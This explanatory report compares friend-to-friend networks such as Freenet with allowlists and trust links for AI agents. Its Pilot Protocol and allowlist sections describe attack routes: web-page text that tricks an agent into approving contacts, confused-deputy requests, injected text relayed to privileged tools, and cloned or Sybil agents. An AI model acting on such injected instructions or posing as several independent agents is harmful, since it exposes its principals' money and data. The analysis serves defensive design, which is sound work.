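# Friend-to-friend networks as a model for limiting which AI agents may communicate, and their weakness to fake identities

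## Agents, contact lists and fake identities: the background

A friend-to-friend network is a computer network in which people connect their machines directly only to those of people they know and have approved. The software developer Dan Bricklin coined the name in 2000. Over the next decade, programmers built several such networks, mostly for private file sharing and messaging. Rogers and Bhatti (2010), in *Private Peer-to-Peer Networks*, attribute the interest to internet surveillance and censorship and to well-publicised lawsuits against file sharers.

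The same design is now a candidate for AI agents that act for different people and organisations and send one another messages. An agent that accepts messages only from known contacts is harder for a stranger to trick. But software is easy to copy, and a party that can create as many agents as it likes, each under a different name, may fill other people's contact lists with agents that appear unrelated. Few researchers have directly compared friend-to-friend networks with networks of agents, so most conclusions about agents must be inferred from older work on people and their computers.

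### Agents and their principals

An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts over several steps using tools, and it may exchange messages with other agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe these steps as a loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government. The model plans how to make progress on a task, the software around it carries out the plan with its tools, the model takes in the result, and the cycle repeats. A program that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense.

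An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that is responsible for its actions. The agent has no legal standing of its own, so if it buys the wrong thing or leaks a document, the injured party has to find the principal.

Many multi-agent systems have only one principal. When a coding assistant splits a job among a dozen helpers, for example, whoever runs it can change the rules for all of them. In other systems the agents belong to different people, and no single principal can do this. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a professor and a student who co-wrote the paper. At present the professor reads a daily list of research updates from an agent, picks out what might matter to the student and writes to ask about it. The student puts the question to another AI tool, edits the answer and sends it back.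 If the professor's agent could ask the student's agent directly, both people would only need to hear the outcome. Chugh and colleagues argue that without such contact people will remain the bottleneck, because they read slowly and can keep up only so many relationships. They add that the agents also compete, because their principals want slightly different things.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) ran a small market this way. Sixty-nine employees of the AI company each received a budget of $100 and told the company's model, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted offers and haggled in an office chat channel, closing deals without human approval. In the version of the market whose deals were honoured, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to swap the goods. The participants were all colleagues, and the organisers gave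 each of them exactly one agent per market, so sellers did not have to worry that several bidders were the same person.

Agents run by strangers first have to find each other. The Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google announced in April 2025, covers this step. Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that an agent's operator publishes an "Agent Card", usually at a standard web address, which names the provider, lists the tasks on offer and states how a caller must authenticate. Another agent reads the card, authenticates and sends a message, then receives either an answer or a task whose progress it can follow. The calling agent cannot see the other agent's reasoning, memory or tools, so it cannot inspect two agents to find out whether one party runs both.

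It is hard to say how much of this traffic exists. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), the project's own announcement, lists more than 150 backing organisations and production use in supply chains and financial services. But an organisation can back a standard without using it, and Rijo counts only 5 of 22 AI firms using A2A. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that firms rarely connect agents deliberately and keep customer-facing agents on narrow tasks. Consumers' own agents, which need no approval from a compliance department, have started to use those firms' services. Strangers' agents seem to have begun communicating, but the practice is at an early stage and its rules are not yet settled.

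### Three rules for who may connect

A network consists of nodes and the links between them. In a network of agents, each agent is a node, and a link is any channel through which one agent can affect another. Reid and colleagues count a shared file as a link if one agent writes to it and another reads it. A trust link is a link that both sides, or someone acting for them, have approved. The nodes and their trust links make up the trust graph.

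Under an open rule, anyone who learns a node's address may connect to it. Most file-sharing networks worked this way, and public servers often handed out the addresses. Private networks admit newcomers only by personal invitation, and Rogers and Bhatti divide them by whom members may connect to after joining. Members of a group-based network may connect to any other member, while users of a friend-to-friend network connect only to people they know. Freenet, a system for publishing and retrieving files anonymously, can run as a friend-to-friend network.

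Arnes and Karlsen (2020), in *Cloudless Friend-to-Friend Networking for Smartphones*, give an example with four phones. The owners of A, B and D all know one another, while C's owner knows only B's. Friendship here is mutual, so if B is a contact of C, then C is a contact of B. It is not transitive. A and C are both friends of B, but that does not make them friends of each other, and A's phone will refuse a call from C. This network uses four of the six possible pairs (A–B, A–D, B–D and B–C). A group-based network with the same members would allow all six.

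C can still reach others indirectly, because B can relay a request from C to A and D, who can pass it to their own friends. The rule therefore limits who can contact a node directly, but how far a message travels depends on the friends who relay it.

Refusing calls from strangers is simple to build. In Arnes and Karlsen's Swirlwave software, each phone stores a contact list with an identifier and a public key for every friend. Two owners add each other outside the network, for instance by holding their phones together. When a call comes in, the phone hangs up if the caller's identifier is not on the list. Otherwise, it checks that the caller can encrypt a new random number with the private key that matches the stored public key.

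The difference between a group and a circle of friends grows with the network. If C's owner brings a fifth phone, E, into a group, E may connect to all four existing members, even though three of their owners have never heard of E's owner. In a friend-to-friend network, E connects only to C. Rogers and Bhatti conclude that group-based networks become less private as they grow, while friend-to-friend networks can in theory stay private at any size. They also point out that an attacker in a group could invite invented members faster than the others can evict them. The group could require a share of its members to approve each invitation, but in a large group most members would be voting on people they do not know.

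Rogers and Bhatti write that friend-to-friend links are "not a panacea" for attacks that use fake identities, though the links do ensure that the identities directly connected to a user belong to different individuals. This works because the user knows those people. For agents, it seems to follow that whoever approves a link has to know the other agent's principal, not just the agent.

An allowlist is a list of the parties an agent may exchange messages with, all others being refused. It differs from a trust link in needing only one side's decision. Owners of agents already use such lists. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, part of the manual for a popular personal agent that people reach through chat apps, describes the choices for direct messages:

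- With "pairing", the default, an unknown sender gets a code and the agent ignores the sender until the owner approves. The code lapses after an hour, and each channel holds at most three pending requests.
- With "allowlist", the agent blocks unknown senders and offers no code.
- With "open", anyone may write, but the owner has to switch this on explicitly.
- With "disabled", the agent ignores direct messages altogether.

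OpenClaw's developers consider it normal for any member of a private, trusted group chat to set the agent to work, which is another example of the group rule. These settings apply to every sender, human or software. They show that all three rules are practical for a working agent, but provide little evidence of how well any of them works when most of the senders are agents too.

### Limited contact and concealment

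A friend-to-friend darknet, a network in which users connect only to trusted contacts, protects its users in two ways. Strangers cannot connect to them, and outsiders cannot see that they take part or whom they know. Rogers and Bhatti discuss both protections under "visibility", and discussions of darknets tend to cover the two together.

A system can easily provide either limited contact or concealment without the other. CSpace, one of the systems in Rogers and Bhatti's survey, let users connect only to friends but found their addresses through a lookup table spread over the participants' computers, and those participants could watch who connected to whom. Tor, a public network for anonymous communication, lets someone run a service without revealing its location to callers, but by default anyone with the address may call. Because Tor also hides who is calling, Arnes and Karlsen, who used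 it only to reach phones, had to add a check to distinguish friends from strangers on the phones.

Agents could apparently use either protection, allowlists or secrecy, without the other. A company could publish an Agent Card publicly and still accept messages only from suppliers on its allowlist. Another could keep its agent out of every registry (a service that records agents' identities or addresses and helps others find them) but answer anyone who found its address. So evidence that limited contact prevents harm does not support hiding the graph, and a good objection to secrecy does not count against allowlists.

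### Three kinds of duplication

A Sybil identity is one of several identities run by a single party that pass as independent participants. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) credits the idea of the Sybil attack to a 2002 paper by the computer scientist John Douceur. A firm with fifty agents that all carry its name has no Sybil identities. The problem arises when others count the fifty agents as independent participants, for example in a vote or a reputation score. One party can also gain by spreading its requests across several agents, even when no one is counting participants. In one experiment, Chugh and colleagues had an adversary use several students' agents to ask a professor's agent about one weekday each, then combine the replies into the professor's weekly calendar.

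It is easy to create fake identities for agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on agents and blockchains, notes that systems for people can tie each account to a unique human body or to a place in a social network, while an agent has no body and costs almost nothing to duplicate. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 human principals, or nearly ninety agents each. These figures do not show how many of the agents posed as independent, but they do show that the number of agents is a poor measure of the number of people behind them.

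Writers on agent security use the word "Sybil" loosely. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) uses it for both a swarm of identities that are each valid and the impersonation of one registered agent. Others apply it to copies of an agent. The word therefore covers at least three different threats, and a defence against one may not work against the others.

Sybil identities, in the strict sense, are new identities that one party registers and passes off as independent. Each has its own genuine credential, so checking credentials does not expose them. Detecting them requires knowing who controls each agent or finding signs of shared control in the pattern of links between agents.

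A clone is a copy of an agent that holds the same credentials and so appears as the same identity. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, warn that an operator can run hundreds of copies of one agent identity at once to inflate its weight in votes and reputation systems. This requires only computing power, not the accomplices a person would need to rig a vote. It should fail wherever the system counts each credential once. Clones also cause a problem for contact lists, because an owner who approves one agent has in effect approved every copy of it. Even without malice, shared credentials make it hard for outsiders to tell which agent did what, and Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared access keys. Tying a credential to one piece of secure hardware makes cloning more expensive, but they do not think this solves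 the problem, because an operator can replicate the secure environment on other machines.

A substitute answers in another agent's place. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes attackers who pose as a trusted agent by tampering with credentials or taking over its identifier. Sometimes they need to do neither, because current systems often recognise an agent by its position in the workflow and accept whatever answers from there, as *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) found. The trust graph looks the same, but a different party is at the end of an existing link. A key check like Swirlwave's would catch a substitute without the right key. A substitute that had stolen the key would pass the check, and nobody else could tell it from a clone.

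Proposals for governing contact between agents take roughly four views. The first would adopt the friend-to-friend darknet unchanged, with contact by approval only and the graph hidden. The second would have the organisation responsible for an agent set its allowlist. The third favours open contact, letting any two agents talk if each can prove its identity. The fourth would regulate messages instead of contacts. These views differ on four questions: what a trust graph can prove about fake identities, whether trust links stay scarce once agents can request and grant them, how much having fewer links slows harmful messages, and what the drawbacks of hiding the graph are.

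## The case for contact-only, hidden networks

Programmers built friend-to-friend networks for people who could get into trouble just for taking part. Supporters of the darknet design believe that connecting only to trusted contacts both keeps strangers away from these people and hides their participation. They add that it defeats fake identities, because an attacker who makes up any number of names still has to win the trust of real people one by one. In 2026 a software developer made much the same case for AI agents.

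### From WASTE to Freenet

Justin Frankel wrote WASTE in 2003 at Nullsoft, an AOL subsidiary. AOL withdrew the program within a day of its release, but other programmers kept it going. WASTE let small groups, with a suggested size of 10 to 50 computers, chat and share files over encrypted links. People admitted one another by swapping public keys. The software then passed keys around the membership and tried to connect everyone to everyone else, so WASTE worked more like a group than a friend-to-friend network. Members could not really expel anyone, because someone cut off by one member could reconnect through another.

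Turtle, which researchers at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam first released in 2004, connected each user's computer only to the computers of friends. Searches passed from friend to friend and results came back the same way, so a snooper could not tell who had asked for a file or who had supplied it. The researchers also meant the design to limit the damage if an attacker took over one computer.

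Freenet, which its original developers now call Hyphanet, has lasted much longer. It cuts documents into encrypted pieces and spreads them over its users' computers, so a censor has no single server to shut down. In early versions, the software chose each computer's connections itself to make searches faster. *Private Communication Through a Network of Trusted Connections*, a 2010 paper by Clarke, Sandberg and colleagues, explained why this was dangerous. The system made it hard to tell who had asked for a document, but it did not hide who was running the software. An attacker could run an ordinary node and collect the internet addresses of more and more participants as the software kept looking for better connections. According to Freenet's project wiki, this weakness let the Chinese firewall block version 0.5.

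Freenet still has a mode, called opennet, that connects users to strangers and exposes them to outside observers. For *Measuring Freenet in the Wild*, Roos, Schiller and colleagues ran 55 modified nodes for eight weeks in the summer of 2012. They logged 58,571 installations and 102,376 internet addresses, and could sort the installations by country, with nearly a quarter in the United States. The researchers deleted the addresses afterwards, but a government could collect addresses the same way and keep them.

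### How Freenet's darknet admits and hides people

The developers added the darknet mode in 2007. To join, a user needs at least one existing user who will agree to a link. If Ana and Ben want to connect their nodes, each gives the other a certificate containing their node's current internet address and cryptographic identifiers. When Ana loads Ben's certificate, her node adds his to its trusted peers and tries to contact his node. Ben's node answers only if he has loaded her certificate. Until then, her node keeps trying at longer and longer intervals. A stranger who obtained Ben's certificate would learn his node's internet address but could not connect to it.

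Ana can still read documents that strangers hold. Freenet gives every document a key, which it treats as a number between 0 and 1, and gives every node a location on the same scale. If Ana's node does not have the document she wants, it passes her request to the friend whose location is closest to the key. That friend's node does the same, and a request that reaches a dead end backs up and takes another route. The document then returns along the path the request took. This routing only works if friends have similar locations, so nodes keep swapping locations until friends' locations are similar.

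A node in this network has the internet addresses of its owner's friends, and it receives the requests they send through it and summaries of the documents they store. It may also receive the locations of friends' friends, but these are numbers that do not identify the people or show where their computers can be found.

This is why Clarke and colleagues think an attacker has to take over one node at a time. Someone who seizes Ana's computer finds only the addresses of Ben and her other friends. To get further, the attacker has to break into Ben's computer or trick him, then start again with his friends. On the older network, a single node could collect addresses indefinitely. The argument holds only if the attacker has no other way to spot Freenet users, such as recognising their traffic patterns.

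Clarke and colleagues say that protection against Sybil attacks is perhaps the largest advantage of contact-only networks over other anonymity networks. An attacker, they write, "gains nothing by presenting multiple identities online". An attacker who fools three users into approving a link gets three links to honest users, whether using one fake node or a thousand. On the opennet, a thousand fake nodes would get connections automatically. The argument is convincing about links to honest users, but the fake nodes could still do harm wherever the network counts nodes or relies on them to store and relay data.

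Hyphanet's developers defended the darknet in similar terms in *Police departments tracking efforts based on false statistics*, a response to documents from a Missouri police department that was tracing opennet users. Each request carries a counter that starts at 18 and normally falls as nodes pass it on. The police assumed that a node sending many requests marked 18, and none marked 17 or 16, must be their source. But for each connection, there is a 50% chance that a node passes requests on without lowering the counter. A node with ten connections would therefore relay requests from about five of them with the counter unchanged, so the chance that a given request was its own is about one in six. The developers conclude that the method accuses the wrong person at least 83% of the time.

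They nevertheless write that a network of strangers, such as the opennet, is "inherently susceptible to Sybil attacks" because colluding nodes can outnumber honest ones. They consider friend-to-friend mode the only defence against a serious attacker, who would first have to persuade a user's friends to betray that user. Opennet connections also change often, so an observer who waits long enough may be able to separate a user's own requests from those of temporary neighbours. A user's friends stay the same, so waiting would not help an observer who used the police's method.

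A drawback of the design is that the people best placed to watch a user are the user's friends. Clarke and colleagues give the example of someone looking up a venereal disease, who might rather hide among the millions on the ordinary web than send the question through people they know. Someone sharing political material that a government suppresses may prefer to go through friends. The 2010 version also offered no defence against an adversary who could watch traffic across the whole network. Hyphanet's *Help* page gives the answer "Probably, on opennet. Maybe, on darknet" to the question of whether some attack will break a user's anonymity, and adds that nobody has yet quantified how safe a careful darknet user is.

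### Freenet in simulation and in practice

A darknet's links are its users' friendships, so its designers cannot choose its shape. If those friendships do not provide short paths between people, no routing method will find documents quickly. Clarke and colleagues assumed, "optimistically" in their own word, that trusted links would form a small world, in which any two people are a few steps apart and friends of the same person tend to know each other.

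Clarke and colleagues could not test this on Freenet itself without exposing its users, so they used public data from PGP, an email encryption system whose users sign one another's keys to vouch for them. In February 2009 the data covered 41,315 people. They counted a link only where two people had signed each other's keys, then kept the largest set in which everyone had at least 20 links to others in the set, which left 1,580 people. Requiring only 10 links left 3,791.

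On the smaller network they simulated a week of use, with people going on and offline, searching for documents and adding new ones. A fifth of the nodes stayed online throughout, and each could store 2,000 documents. The simulations tested two possible weaknesses:

- **Storage.** As the network filled up, success depended on which documents people wanted. Searches did at least as well when some documents were much more popular than others as when demand was even.
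- **Departures.** Some nodes left for good and took their documents with them. The network coped well, because continuing requests made new copies elsewhere. Many documents disappeared only when membership was very unstable.

Clarke and colleagues used the larger network to test whether darknet and opennet users could share one system. Users with fewer than 20 connections could add strangers to reach 20, and dropped those strangers when more of their friends came online. They varied the share of nodes using the opennet and found no sign that mixing the two groups made searches slower or less successful.

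These results are encouraging, but they come from unusually well-connected people. The 1,580 make up less than 4% of the PGP users in the data, and the 3,791 about 9%. Most newcomers to a darknet would have far fewer than 20 friends on it. Clarke and colleagues themselves warn that if new users each link to only one person, the graph becomes a tree and routing "will fail completely". A tree has only one path between any two nodes, so one computer going offline can cut off everyone behind it.

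In April 2014 Roos and colleagues tested a small, poorly connected darknet on the live network. They joined ten darknet nodes to the opennet through a single monitoring node, which received 3.54 million requests over 140 hours and sent nearly half of them into the darknet. Only 0.08% of those succeeded, compared with 8.46% of the requests the monitoring node sent to opennet nodes. This is an extreme case, and the figures cover requests going into the darknet, not those its own users made. Still, the result suggests that the simulated mixture worked because its darknet users had many links to everyone else.

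Most users have not chosen the darknet. Freenet's wiki described the opennet in 2017 as the way most nodes connected, and Hyphanet's help page still reports that most people use it. Babenhauserheide (2022), *Changes in Freenet since 2007*, a talk by one of the developers, says the opennet lived "far longer than we expected". According to the same talk, the developers could put off fixing Pitch Black, a known attack on darknet routing, for 14 years because the opennet worked. There seems to be no published count of darknet users. Clarke and colleagues predicted this, because a network that hides its members well is also hard to measure.

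The software is still used and developed. A different project has taken over the name Freenet. The original team continues as Hyphanet and released a new version in February 2026. Hyphanet recommends the opennet for an easy start and a network of friends for the most privacy. In darknet mode, a node may now also connect to friends' friends for speed, which slightly loosens the original rule. The stated goal is still a global friend-to-friend darknet, and the help page calls this a "techno-social experiment" that depends on whether people have enough friends willing to use the software.

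Adoption of the darknet was weak because people found it hard to recruit their friends or did not think the extra safety was worth the trouble. This is not evidence that its protection fails. Organisations that run agents may find recruitment easier, because a company already knows its suppliers and customers and has reasons to connect to them, but this is an inference and holds only if those partners adopt the same system.

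### Pilot Protocol and the case for agents

Pilot Protocol applies much of this thinking to AI agents. Its specification, *Pilot Protocol* (Teodor, 2026), is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. The draft is an independent submission from April 2026, not a standard, and its stated expiry date was 8 October 2026. The draft, a companion document and the project's blog all come from the protocol's developer, so they are a good guide to how the protocol should work but weak evidence of how well it works.

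Teodor (2026), the companion document, argues in *Problem Statement* that existing ways of establishing trust are poorly suited to agents. Web certificates depend on outside authorities. SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers, often accepts an unfamiliar key on first contact and relies on a human to check it. Common login systems connect a user to a service, not two equals. None requires both parties to agree before either can reach the other. Teodor thinks mutual agreement should be the starting point for agents from different organisations.

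Teodor also wants agents to be private by default. The blog post Pilot Protocol's *Trust Model* compares this with A2A, a protocol in which agents publish cards describing themselves. An attacker who reads a card learns what the agent can do and where to send it malicious messages, and one who collects all of a company's cards can map its agents. The post accepts that a weather service has no reason to hide, but argues that most agents in production do, because they handle sensitive data or have special permissions. It gives no figures to support this.

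Pilot's central registry gives each agent an address that stays the same when the agent moves to another machine. Suppose a manufacturer wants its agent to talk to a supplier's. The process has five steps:

1. The manufacturer's agent can look up the supplier's agent by name. If that agent is private, the registry returns nothing, just as it would for a name that does not exist. The manufacturer has to get the agent's Pilot address some other way, perhaps from the supplier's staff.
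2. The manufacturer's agent sends a signed request with its own address, its public key and a justification, which is a short explanation of why it wants to connect.
3. The registry holds the request until the supplier's agent collects it, because the manufacturer's agent does not yet know where the other one runs.
4. If the supplier's side approves, each agent stores the other's public key and the registry records the two as a trust pair.
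5. The registry now gives each agent the other's internet address, and they connect directly over an encrypted link.

Neither company can see the other's remaining agents. The registry also rejects any request to list all agents on the main network, which every agent joins by default.

The blog and the draft differ on some of the cryptography. In the blog, the signature covers the whole request, so nobody can change the justification on the way. The draft requires a signature over only the two agents' numbers when a request is relayed, so a compromised registry could apparently replace the justification that the supplier reads. Each agent in the blog also creates its own private key, which stays on its machine. In the draft, the registry issues the keys, so it could keep copies and impersonate any agent.

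Approval can happen in three ways. Pilot approves a link automatically if both agents have asked to connect to each other, or if both belong to a smaller network set up for a particular purpose, such as a joint project. Otherwise the request waits for the receiving agent's operator to accept or reject it. The draft lists all three as "auto-approval", although the last is manual. According to the blog, operators can also write their own rules, for instance to approve any request whose justification matches a certain pattern.

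These shortcuts weaken the comparison with friendship. In Freenet, two people have to load each other's certificates. In Pilot, an agent might send a request without its operator noticing, and if the other agent has also sent one, the link needs no human review. An attacker could send a request to a target and then plant text on a web page that persuades the target to send one back. Teodor concedes in the companion document that hidden instructions may lead an agent to approve contacts it should reject, so the trust model "provides a mechanism, not a policy". A rule that matches justifications seems even weaker, because the applicant writes the justification.

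Either side can end a link with one command, which deletes the other agent's key, closes any open connection and notifies the other agent. The blog contrasts this with the passwords programs use to reach online services, which several systems may have stored and can take minutes to cancel everywhere. The advantage seems real for a single pair of agents, but ending the link cannot take back what the other side has already learned, including the internet address where the agent was running.

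### Containing a compromised agent

The blog's main security argument is about what happens after an attacker takes control of an agent. On an open network, the attacker can use that agent to find and contact every other agent. On Pilot, the blog claims, a captured agent cannot list the network's members and can reach only the contacts that have approved it. Once those contacts revoke their trust, the attacker can no longer reach them either. Turtle's designers had hoped to confine damage in the same way, and the argument closely resembles the one about taking over Freenet nodes one at a time.

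The benefit could be large. Suppose a network has 1,000 agents with eight contacts each. An attacker who captures one agent can write directly to all 999 others on an open network, but only to that agent's eight contacts on a contact-only network. Capturing all eight would let the attacker reach up to 56 more, for a total of 64. Each further step requires another successful attack and gives the owners more time to notice. These numbers are only illustrative, and in its documents the developer supports the claim with reasoning rather than staged attacks, though the draft does report 983 software tests and trials in five cloud regions.

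Pilot's rules also leave gaps in the containment. Members of a special-purpose network can list one another, obtain one another's internet addresses and receive automatic approval. If the captured agent belongs to such a network with 200 members, the attacker can reach all of them, however few contacts the agent had. The attacker can also look up public agents and send new requests in the captured agent's name, and some recipients may recognise the name and accept. The blog's phrase "Trust set only" therefore applies only if the agent belongs to no special-purpose network and the attacker gains no further approvals.

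Cutting off the captured agent may also take longer than the blog suggests. The revocation command acts on one pair at a time, so each contact presumably has to hear about the attack and then run the command. An administrator who controls the registry might act faster, but that is a benefit of central control, not of trusted contacts.

### What Pilot changes, and what it costs

Pilot differs from Freenet's darknet most obviously in its registry. Freenet's darknet has no central party that everyone must trust, and nobody holds a list of its users. Pilot's registry stores every agent's address and public key and records every trust pair. Teodor acknowledges that someone who broke into it could redirect traffic, impersonate agents by substituting keys, and collect information about who is registered. Outsiders may be able to see some of this without breaking in, because even encrypted packets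 carry the sender's number in readable form, and an observer on the route can tell which machines are communicating. The trust graph is hidden from other agents but not from whoever runs the service, and *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) analysed the links among 626 agents without reading their messages.

Whether a central registry is acceptable depends on whom the users fear. A dissident cannot rely on a registry that a government might seize. A company that mainly wants to keep strangers' messages away from its agents may accept one, as it already accepts cloud providers and email services. The registry also makes tasks such as keeping an audit log of who connected to whom easier for the company.

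Pilot also drops Freenet's relaying. A Freenet user with a few friends can obtain documents from thousands of strangers, because friends pass requests along. Pilot connects two approved agents directly. If a firewall blocks the connection, a central service, not other agents, forwards their encrypted packets. An agent with five contacts can therefore exchange messages only with those five, unless one of them chooses to pass something on.

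This removes some of Freenet's problems. Friends do not see each other's requests to third parties, and routing does not fail if newcomers have only one contact each. It also makes the network less useful to newcomers, who gain nothing from their contacts' contacts. That is a reasonable trade for agents that need to reach a few known partners, but an agent that has to find the cheapest of 500 unfamiliar suppliers would get little from such a network.

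The blog acknowledges that discovery is harder, because two private agents that have never communicated need an outside introduction to find each other. It describes this as intentional and compares it to people meeting through a shared acquaintance or an explicit request. The comparison is fair, but introductions take people's time, and saving that time is one of the main reasons to let agents talk to each other.

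The blog describes two options for agents that need to meet strangers. An operator can make an agent public with a single setting, so that others can look it up, or publish an A2A card on an ordinary website, with the agent's Pilot address in place of a web address. Anyone can then read the card and send a request, but the agent's side still decides whether to accept.

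## The case for allowlists set by the organisation responsible

Pilot Protocol leaves each approval to the receiving agent or the person who runs it. Under the second view, the organisation that has to answer for the agent decides instead. Its security staff would list the parties that each agent may exchange messages with, and software outside the agents would enforce the list. Agents would still refuse strangers, as in a darknet, but the staff could see every link at once, so the network would not be secret from the organisation.

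Most of the case comes from two documents published in 2026. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote a framework for the Australian government, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Neither document discusses darknets, so the comparison with them is an inference.

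### Why the organisation should decide

An agent has no legal standing and may not exist a week later, so its principal bears the consequences of its mistakes. Reid and colleagues therefore want an identifiable party to be accountable for each agent and for the limits on what it may do. An organisation can hardly be accountable for limits that the agent, or a single employee, is free to change.

Agents are also poor judges of whom to trust. Developers generally do not train language models to question the authority of whoever writes the prompt, so an agent tends to treat another agent's request as legitimate. An agent without permission to do something can therefore get it done by asking an agent that has permission, which security engineers call the "confused deputy" problem. An attacker could presumably persuade an agent to approve a new contact in the same way. The Australian Cyber Security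 Centre and its partners advise organisations to stop agents from changing their own privileges, and the right to communicate with a new contact seems to be such a privilege.

Individual owners see only their own links. Suppose one employee lets an agent that reads web pages send summaries to a planning agent, and another lets the planning agent instruct the agent that pays invoices. Each link is reasonable alone, but together they give anyone who can publish a web page a possible route to the company's money. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, lists this as a known pattern, in which an attacker's text can pass through several honest agents to a tool with special permissions. Someone who can see the whole graph can find such a route and cut it.

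The drawback is that the people who can see everything become a target. Yang and colleagues point out that wide visibility makes attacks easier to detect and trace to their source, but also concentrates sensitive information and control in one place. An attacker who broke into the system that holds the allowlists could connect any agent to any other. But a company already keeps a directory of its employees' accounts and permissions, and Reid and colleagues recommend adding agents to it. This would extend an existing risk without creating a new kind.

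### Who controls a link

How much of this an organisation can do depends on who runs the other agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. They sort safeguards by who can apply them, and we can infer from this who controls a link in each tier.

| Tier | Who draws a link | Who enforces the list | Who removes a link |
|---|---|---|---|
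| Singular governance: one organisation runs every agent | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation, at both ends |
| Federated governance: several organisations share a set of rules | Both organisations, within the shared rules | Each organisation at its own end, and any shared platform between them | Either organisation, or the platform |
| Open environments: no common authority | Each side decides for itself | Each side, at its own end only | Either side can stop talking, but cannot expel the other |

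A help-desk agent that passes tickets to specialist agents in the same company is an example of singular governance. Even here, removing an agent takes care, because any helpers it has started may keep running after it stops. Reid and colleagues suggest passing the shutdown signal on to the helpers and giving each one a time limit in case the signal fails. They also warn that organisations may wrongly assume they are in this tier. For example, a customer-service agent may look like an internal system, but a customer might use an AI browser to deal with it.

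Under federated governance, the organisations negotiate the rules or accept those of a marketplace. An agreement binds the organisations, and the shared technical systems that carry messages can use an allowlist to restrict agents to monitored channels. A marketplace can suspend an agent that breaks the rules. But once a purchase from another organisation has gone through, or customer data has been sent to it, the first organisation cannot reverse the purchase or recover the data on its own.

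Nobody automatically sees the whole graph in this tier. Each organisation keeps its own logs and cannot inspect its partners' agents, so an exchange that runs through three companies leaves three partial records. To join them, the companies need a common identity system and records that each company signs. A marketplace might then see every link between its members, but not the links within each member.

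The agreement could also limit fake identities, because it binds organisations as well as their agents. It could cap the number of agents that each member enters, much like Anthropic's office market, where each employee had one agent. The cap would fail if one party could join under several company names, so the marketplace would have to check who owns its members.

In open environments, Reid and colleagues advise an organisation to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. The organisation can stay out, or it can restrict its agent to a narrow job in which strangers can do little damage. If it wants a more capable agent to deal with strangers, it needs what they call a counterparty engagement policy. The policy states which outside agents its own agents may deal with, how much may be at stake, what proof is necessary and when to withdraw. For a purchasing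 agent, such a policy might read:

- The agent may ask any supplier for a price, but may buy only from registered companies.
- It may spend up to $500 with a new supplier without a person's approval.
- Before a purchase, the supplier's agent must present a credential that identifies the company behind it.
- The agent must stop dealing with a supplier whose agent changes agreed terms or asks to move to another messaging service.

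The policy admits parties that pass a test, while an ordinary allowlist admits parties by name. An allowlist therefore still blocks an attacker who returns under a new name, whereas the policy gives the attacker another chance to pass the test. If the credential check were weak, an attacker with 100 identities could take $500 through each, or $50,000 in all. The organisation would therefore need to limit its total dealings with new suppliers as well as its dealings with each one. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on the total resources an agent can use, which would serve this purpose.

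### One message under an enforced allowlist

Suppose a furniture retailer's stock agent wants to order 400 chairs from a wholesaler's sales agent. Both companies belong to a marketplace whose server carries the messages. Under an enforced allowlist, the order would go through five steps:

1. **Identify the sender.** The message arrives with an identifier that belongs to this stock agent alone, not a login that all the retailer's agents share.
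2. **Check the credential.** The agent proves that it holds the private key that matches its identifier, and the server proves its own identity in return. The server then consults its registry and refuses any agent or key that is missing from it.
3. **Look up the pair and the purpose.** The server looks for a current entry that lets this stock agent send orders to this sales agent. An entry for price enquiries would not be enough.
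4. **Deliver or refuse.** If there is a matching entry, the server passes the order on. Otherwise the sales agent never sees it.
5. **Log the decision.** The server records the sender, the recipient, the purpose and the outcome, including refusals, in a place where the agents cannot alter the record.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend most of these measures separately: unique keys for each agent, two-way authentication, a registry that excludes unknown agents, a central policy check for each action and a common log of exchanges between agents. They do not describe a lookup by pair and purpose, but it is a natural way to apply their advice to contacts between agents. *Agent Networks Framework* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a server that performs some of these checks for a network operator. It authenticates both agents before they can open a session through it, and it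 can block an agent's messages based on that agent's identity or permissions. However, the proposal also lets agents contact each other directly, which would bypass the server's checks.

The check has to happen outside the agent. If the stock agent consulted the list itself, an attacker who hijacked the agent could make it ignore the list. A server that the agent cannot reconfigure would still block any message the list doesn't allow.

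The server also has to check every message against the current list. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then realises during several days of negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000. The buyer corrects the limit in the company's system, but the agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. Similarly, an agent that relies on last week's list of contacts may keep ordering from a wholesaler that the retailer dropped on Monday.

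A message's purpose is the hardest thing to check. An order form with fields for product, quantity and price leaves little room for anything else. If the agents write in ordinary prose, the server may have to rely on the purpose the sender declares, and a message marked as an order could contain an instruction to reveal customer records. Even with a form, the two companies may mean different things by a field such as "deadline".

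The five steps also would not stop a clone with a copy of the stock agent's key. The log might reveal the clone if the same key appeared on two machines at once, but by then the server would already have delivered some of the clone's messages.

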